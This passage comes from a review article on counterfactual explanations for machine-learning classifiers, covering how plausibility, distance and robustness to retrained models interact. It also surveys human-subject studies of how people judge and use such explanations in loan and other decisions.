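| Moons | −20% | −33% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | +2%* | −12% | 98% | 86% |
| Adult | 0%* | +5%* | 99% | 68% |
| California Housing | −11% | +33% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | −27% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | +22% | 100% | 94% |
| MNIST | −6% | +41% | 100% | 100% |

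The counterfactuals became significantly more plausible on seven of the nine datasets. In Altmeyer and colleagues' table, the L1 distance fell on only four datasets and rose by 1.7% on average, although they write that it fell on most. Among the five real datasets, the distance fell only on credit card default, where the share of valid counterfactuals dropped from 100% to 72%. If the missing 28% were people who needed large changes, leaving them out would have lowered the average distance for that dataset.

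On the moons data, plausibility and proximity clearly both improved, without any loss of validity. This is compatible with the inequality between the distances to the closest and the plausible counterfactual, because that inequality applies to a single model. A different model's plausible counterfactual can be closer to the input, and ECCCo does not find the closest counterfactual for either model.

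A model can reduce the distance that realism adds if its plausible counterfactuals move closer to the original input or its unrealistic ones move farther away. Only the first change makes realistic advice easier to follow. The robustness tests suggest that the second happened on the real data. Small adversarial changes reduced some ordinary models' accuracy almost to zero, while the models from counterfactual training remained much more accurate. Altmeyer and colleagues similarly attribute a rise in distance on MNIST to the ordinary model's adversarial solutions, which needed only small changes to the input.

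The paper's headline figure, a 19% average reduction in cost, applies when some features, such as age, cannot change. In that case, the method ignores implausibility in those features during training, which should make the model rely more on the others. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that it does for a linear classifier, under certain assumptions about the data.

This mechanism doesn't explain the results on real data well. The distance fell most on GMSC, by 66%, even though the measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. On the credit card default data, sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero, but the distance increased by 18%.

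Neither approach is model-agnostic. ECCCo needs the gradients of the model's logits. Counterfactual training needs gradients and control over the training, so a lender can use it, but an outsider who can only query the lender's model cannot.

### Recommendations under another model

An applicant may need months to follow a recommendation, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. Even without new data, the lender could have chosen a different model that predicts about equally well but disagrees about some individuals. The existence of such models is called predictive multiplicity.

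In 2020, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether recommendations remain valid after such a change. They compared three methods on GMSC and HELOC: Growing Spheres, Actionable Recourse (an integer-programming method for linear models), and their own latent-space search. For each method, they generated recommendations with one model and counted how many remained valid under others. Some of the other models were of the same type as the first and had error rates within five percentage points of it. They also tested recommendations from linear models on random forests, and vice versa.

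The latent method's recommendations stayed valid more often on almost every test. The exception was HELOC, where they did slightly worse when moving from random forests to linear models. They also tended to require larger percentile shifts on both datasets, both in total and for the most affected feature.

The next table shows the recommendations for one refused GMSC applicant, who is 36 and has three dependants.

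| Feature | Original | Growing Spheres | Actionable Recourse | Latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | 3 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments over 90 days late | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Monthly income | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |
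| Credit lines | 3 | 3.03 | 3 | 3 |
| Property loans | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

Growing Spheres produces a counterfactual with a negative number of property loans. The Actionable Recourse counterfactual has one fewer payment that is 30–59 days late and two more that are 60–89 days late. The latent method's counterfactual removes all seven late payments and changes little else. It is the only coherent profile of the three, but the applicant cannot undo past late payments.

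The odd advice from Actionable Recourse may still be useful to someone auditing the lender, because it suggests that the linear model counts some late payments in an applicant's favour. This can happen when a model contains several closely related features. The latent method's recommendation hides this behaviour, which is a practical example of the faithfulness objection.

Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the latent method's robustness to the distribution of late payments. People whom the model correctly approves mostly pay on time, and the latent method's recommendations closely match their payment records. Actionable Recourse often leaves late payments unchanged because it stays near the original profile. Any accurate model is likely to approve someone who resembles the typical reliable borrower, but approval of a borrower with several late payments may depend on one model's weights.

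They also derive an upper limit on the average cost of satisfying two models at once. The limit grows with the difference between the models' scores for refused applicants. Two models can have the same overall accuracy and score refused applicants very differently, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a recommendation will last.

### PROPLACE and guarantees for bounded changes

Realism made the latent recommendations more durable on average, but did not guarantee that any individual applicant's recommendation would last. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) adds such a guarantee to the optimisation problem. Its method, PROPLACE, searches for the nearest plausible input that every model in a set Δ classifies as approved. The set contains all networks that have the same architecture as the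 lender's and whose parameters each differ from the lender's by at most δ.

For a linear model, the condition has a simple form. The least favourable change lowers the score by δ for each unit of the input's L1 norm, ‖x′‖₁ (the sum of the absolute feature values), and by another δ through the constant b. Every model in the set therefore approves x′ exactly when

$$w \cdot x' + b \;\ge\; \delta\,\bigl(\lVert x' \rVert_1 + 1\bigr)$$

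The robustness condition requires the counterfactual to lie a certain amount past the boundary. This condition does not depend on where real cases lie, so PROPLACE needs a separate plausibility requirement. PROPLACE builds the plausible region from the applicant's nearest training cases that satisfy the robustness condition.

For neural networks, PROPLACE alternates between two problems:

1. Find the nearest plausible input that all the models considered so far approve.
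2. Find the model in Δ that gives this input the lowest score. If that model refuses it, add the model to the list and return to step 1.

The search ends when every model in Δ assigns the input to the desired class. In a comparison with six other methods on four datasets, PROPLACE had the best robustness and plausibility, and its counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs than those of the other highly robust methods.

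The method needs all the model's parameters, so it is not model-agnostic. Its guarantee covers only small parameter changes. Retraining a network from new random weights can change its parameters greatly even if its predictions stay almost the same, and the guarantee does not cover replacing the network with a random forest.

### Realism or distance past the boundary

Plausible counterfactuals may survive retraining because they are realistic, or because they lie farther past the decision boundary. Jiang and colleagues argue that ordinary counterfactuals fail because they are close to the boundary, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues emphasise support from the data. A small example shows that realism and extra distance protect against different changes.

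Suppose the second feature is always zero in real cases. A model with weights (1, 2) approves anyone who scores at least 1, and a refused applicant is at (0, 0). The table shows whether four counterfactuals remain valid after three possible changes to the model.

| Counterfactual | L2 distance | Threshold rises to 1.1 | Weights become (1, 1) | Weights become (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest: (0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 | no | no | no |
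| Same direction, farther: (0.45, 0.89) | 1.00 | yes | yes | no |
| Plausible: (1, 0) | 1.00 | no | yes | yes |
| Plausible, past the boundary: (1.22, 0) | 1.22 | yes | yes | yes |

Neither change in the weights affects any real case, so the data can't rule out either one. The plausible counterfactual stays valid under both because it doesn't depend on the second feature. But it lies exactly on the boundary, so a slightly higher threshold invalidates it. The unrealistic counterfactual at the same distance stays valid under the higher threshold but becomes invalid when the second weight drops to zero. The last counterfactual stays valid under all three changes, but its total distance is 2.7 times that of the closest one. It also satisfies PROPLACE's condition for δ = 0.09.

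The experiments on GMSC and HELOC do not separate the two effects. The latent recommendations were more realistic than the others but also required larger changes, and Pawelczyk and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal model confidence. Removing seven late payments probably takes the applicant in the table well past the decision boundary, and that distance may explain much of the robustness in cases like this one.

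The HELOC exception suggests that realism alone is not enough to keep a counterfactual valid under a different model. A linear model and a random forest can have similar accuracy but have decision boundaries in different places among real cases, so one may reject a realistic profile that the other narrowly approves.

A direct test would move the closest counterfactuals farther past the boundary until the model is as confident about them as about the plausible ones, then compare how many of each remain valid after retraining. One could also run PROPLACE with the same δ but without its plausible region. Any remaining difference in validity under independently retrained models would be better evidence that realism itself has an effect.

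## What experiments with people show

The measures of realism so far rely on data and models, not people's judgments. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) distinguishes computational plausibility, which is fit with the data, from psychological plausibility, which is how believable a counterfactual seems to the person reading it. If the two differ, a method can move a counterfactual farther from an applicant to fit the data better without making it more believable to them.

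### What makes a counterfactual seem plausible

The largest body of evidence concerns how similar a counterfactual is to what actually happened. In *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021) report seven studies with 6,405 participants. People judged a counterfactual event more plausible when the imagined world seemed more like the real one. The event also seemed more plausible when they attended to what the two worlds had in common, and less plausible when they attended to the differences. Software that highlights only the changed features may therefore make its counterfactuals less believable.

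Another account links plausibility to ease of imagining. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) describe the classic example of two travellers who miss their flights, one by only a few minutes. People find it easier to imagine that traveller catching the flight, and also judge it more plausible. But when people imagine the same counterfactual repeatedly, it becomes easier to imagine and seems less plausible. In three experiments, Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026, *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking*) asked people to imagine alternatives to past events. They conclude that plausibility may depend partly on how vivid the imagined event is, but not on how difficult it feels to imagine.

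Kuhl and colleagues cite a psychological model in which a scenario is plausible only if it fits what the person already knows. According to the review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, when people come up with their own counterfactuals, they make as few independent changes as possible while staying consistent with what they know about the situation.

Psychological plausibility therefore depends on both similarity, which favours the closest counterfactual, and prior knowledge, which favours one that fits the data if the person knows what the data look like. A loan officer would immediately notice that a 22-year-old is unlikely to have seven years of full-time work, but someone new to the domain would have to rely mostly on similarity.

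### The alien feeding game

Kuhl and colleagues compared the two kinds of counterfactual directly. In their online game, players look after a pack of ten aliens and choose up to six leaves from each of five unfamiliar plants. Each choice multiplies the size of the pack by a factor between 0 and 2, which a decision tree predicts using rules the players do not know. The factor rises with the number of leaves from plant 2, but only if the player also gives one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. The other two plants have no effect.

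The game lasted 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw their last two choices, each with a counterfactual that would have produced a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw only counterfactuals from the tree's training data, which the researchers counted as plausible. They expected the second group to learn more, because its examples would give a more accurate picture of the data.

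The researchers recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 26 who failed quality checks set in advance, for example by answering too quickly or repeating the same choice. That left 40 people in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

The closest group did better, with larger packs in round 11 (d = 0.69) and round 12 (d = 1.10), where d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly in any earlier round or in their overall average. They chose equally quickly and rated the explanations similarly. For example, the average helpfulness rating was 3.70 in the closest group and 3.64 in the plausible group.

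The evidence for a difference in round 11 is weaker than it looks. The printed t values for rounds 11 and 12 appear to be swapped. With them swapped back, round 11 has a p-value of 0.012, which does not seem to be corrected for comparing 12 rounds. A correction would raise it to about 0.14. The difference in round 12 would still be significant.

Final pack size also magnifies small differences in skill, because each round multiplies the previous pack. If two players start with ten aliens, and one multiplies the pack by 1.2 each round and the other by 1.3, they have 89 and 233 after 12 rounds.

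One result, however, weakly favors the plausible counterfactuals. After the game, players said which plants mattered. Random answers would be right for 2.5 of the five plants on average. The plausible group averaged 3.21, which was significantly better than chance, and the closest group averaged 2.85, which was not. Both groups beat chance when asked which plants did not matter. The groups did not differ significantly from each other on either question, so this is only a hint that the plausible counterfactuals taught people more about the rule. Still, it means the larger packs are not clear evidence of better understanding.

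Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest counterfactuals seemed more plausible to players because they were more similar to the players' choices. These counterfactuals may also have been easier to understand, or have motivated players by showing how narrowly they had missed a better result. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Realism is unlikely to help novices much in an abstract task. Nobody knows what aliens normally eat, so players cannot recognise an unusual diet. They can also change the amount of each plant freely and independently, so every counterfactual is actionable. Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusion to novices exploring an unfamiliar system.

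The design of the data also limits the conclusion. The full dataset contained every combination of plants equally often, and the researchers drew a smaller training set from it so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. Combinations outside the training set were therefore just as realistic as those inside it. The plausible group received more distant counterfactuals that were no more realistic, so the experiment is better evidence that distance can slow learning than that realism does.

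### Counterfactuals that people make themselves

People behave differently when they create counterfactuals in a domain they know. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. The students were given the correct label and the network's label for each digit, then added or erased pixels to help the network label it correctly. Half were told to make the smallest changes needed. Five more students did the same task in a pilot with 30 misread sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

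The researchers also ran four counterfactual methods on the same images. People changed the digits significantly more, in both L1 and L2 distance, than Wachter and colleagues' method, CEM and the prototype method did. Only the latent method REVISE made comparable changes, with a higher L1 distance than people and a similar L2 distance. People made smaller edits when told to change as little as possible, but their edits were still larger than those of the automated methods.

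The table compares the results for digits. Confidence is the network's average probability for the correct class when parts of it are switched off at random. IM1 compares reconstruction errors, and lower is better. The outlier score is based on the local outlier factor, but here higher is better. The last column shows how well the counterfactuals work as training examples for a simple classifier, relative to typical real digits.

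| Counterfactuals from | Confidence | IM1 | Outlier score | Use as training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 43% |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 46% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50% |

The digit counterfactuals that people made scored best on every measure except the outlier score, although their lead was small on two of those measures. The difference is easier to see in the sketches. When the network mistook a sketch of a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the automated methods either made almost invisible changes to a few pixels or found no counterfactual.

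Before making these comparisons, Delaney and colleagues averaged all the participants' versions of each image. Averaging can bring the result closer to the original image but never farther from it than the typical distance of the individual versions, so people's own edits were, on average, at least as large as reported. But averaging removes individual quirks, so it may have made the human counterfactuals look more typical than most of the individual drawings.

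Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to a typical member of the new class. But the experiment shows what people draw, which may not be what they would find most useful to read. As described, the editing tool gave no sign of when the network's label changed, so participants who wanted to be sure of changing it had to go well past the decision boundary. It is also hard to make the faint changes that an optimiser can make with a pen. Finally, participants were asked to help the program rather than explain its mistake.

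### Ratings and automated measures

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether automated measures predict people's opinions of counterfactuals. They generated 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, on mushroom edibility, obesity level and heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 of them on understandability, plausibility, detail and overall satisfaction, and also rated the accuracy of the model's prediction. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into a quality score.

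They compared this score with seven automated measures, including the number of changed features, the L1 distance and the distance to the nearest training cases. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with quality (r = 0.31), and the other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value. The trust score is the distance to the nearest cases of any other class divided by the distance to the nearest cases of the predicted class, so it measures plausibility for the desired class.

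The correlations differed between datasets. For mushrooms, the number of changes, their total size and the distance to training cases all correlated negatively with some of the ratings or the quality score. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive. The average independence of the changed features from one another had a negative correlation for mushrooms and a positive one for obesity. For heart disease, no correlations were significant.

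However, the direction of these preferences is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so a low number is a good rating unless the researchers reversed the scale, which the paper does not mention. The published averages suggest that they did not. Understandability averaged 1.87, while the other questions averaged between 2.12 and 2.20. This means that most people found the explanations understandable, unless the scale was reversed, in which case most did not, which is less likely for simple tables with the changes highlighted.

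If the correlations use the original scale, the mushroom results mean that people preferred more and larger changes and gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores. Whatever the scale, the overall correlations are weak, and the mushroom and obesity results disagree.

Combining the measures did not help much in predicting the ratings. The researchers trained models on every possible combination of the seven measures, and most did worse than guessing the average rating. The best model for satisfaction with the heart disease explanations accounted for about a third of the variation, but it was the best of 127 combinations and there were only 25 counterfactuals, so chance may explain some of that result.

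The study used 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more. All of them came from the prototype method, which aims for both proximity and plausibility. Participants never had to choose between a close but unrealistic counterfactual and a realistic but distant one, so the study does not test the trade-off directly.

### Loans and other familiar decisions

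A direct test would vary realism and distance separately in a familiar domain. Suppose that income and savings usually rise together. One counterfactual could raise both for an applicant, and another could raise income by the same amount but lower savings by as much as the first raised them. Both counterfactuals are equally far from the applicant under L0, L1 and L2, but only the first fits the usual pattern. A second comparison could keep realism constant and vary the distance. No published study seems to have made both comparisons, although several address part of the question.

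Some of the evidence favours realism. Delaney and colleagues describe experiments by Förster and colleagues, in which people rated counterfactuals for realism, typicality and suitability. Förster and colleagues' own optimisation method scored higher than Wachter and colleagues' method on all three. But the two methods differ in several ways, so realism alone may not explain the better ratings.

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) came closer to varying distance alone in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*. They recruited 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan, collected their profiles and told them all that an AI system had rejected their application. Each participant then received five counterfactuals chosen from 4,057 profiles collected from other people. The counterfactuals were therefore all real profiles, but their distance from the participant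 varied widely.

Distance had no significant effect on whether people considered a counterfactual a reasonable explanation for the rejection, but it did affect how willing they were to act on it. Willingness was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. One participant said of a change in working hours, "I'd do it in a heartbeat", while others faced with ten or more changes objected to the time and money involved.

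The result for reasonableness is hard to interpret because the suggested changes were to features that had not caused the rejection. The fictional lender rejected any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, and every participant had asked for a third. The profiles left out income and listed 16 other features, such as job title and hours of remote work. One participant gave the lowest rating to the suggestion to work remotely for two more hours a day, commenting "Almost same", and the change would indeed not have secured the loan. This is less of a problem for the result on willingness to act, because people can judge how hard a change would be whatever the lender's rule is.

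Distance formulas are also the same for everyone, but people disagree about which changes are hard. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), 20 people chose between pairs of counterfactuals for rejected loans. The researchers picked pairs in which one counterfactual was closer by L1 distance and the other was closer by a distance that used the researchers' own difficulty weights. Participants chose the one closer by L1 distance about 64% of the time and the one closer by the weighted distance 36% of the time, though these figures may not hold for ordinary pairs.

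In the main study, 41 people each made 25 such choices, which the researchers used to estimate how hard each person found each type of change. In a second session, participants chose between a counterfactual with a small plain L1 distance and one with a small personally weighted distance. They chose the personally weighted one 80% of the time. A counterfactual may therefore be farther away by plain L1 distance and still feel closer to the applicant.

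One participant also considered an income rise of more than 20% unrealistic because it would require a new job, and another rejected any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. These limits concern actionability rather than how well a counterfactual fits the data. The researchers generated each feature independently, so no combination broke a pattern in the data, and the study therefore doesn't test whether people notice unusual combinations.

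Research on this personal effort is at an early stage. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, write that nobody had seriously benchmarked the formulas for effort, either by computer or with people. Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, modelled the satisfaction of over 200 people from their ratings of qualities such as feasibility, trust and completeness. But this model needs human ratings as inputs, so a search algorithm cannot use it in place of a distance formula.

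Any benefit from greater realism may also be hard to detect if counterfactuals themselves have little effect. Delaney and colleagues' review found mixed results. Counterfactuals helped people understand a simulated drink-driving app, but did not improve their knowledge in a study of insulin advice. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared single counterfactuals with interval ones, which give a range of values. Only the interval ones significantly improved understanding and trust compared with no explanation.

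Experts may reject a counterfactual for reasons unrelated to distance or fit with the data. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports how judges responded to counterfactuals for the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Some counterfactuals added a pending charge, which is realistic, but several judges saw no reason to consider it because the defendant had none. They treated the counterfactual as a claim about the defendant, although it was meant to show how the tool worked.

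One judge did use the counterfactuals to assess the tool, and said they might trust it less if a hypothetical change caused a large shift in its recommendation, such as from one phone call a month to electronic monitoring. A close counterfactual would be more useful for this check, because a large shift is more worrying when a small change causes it.
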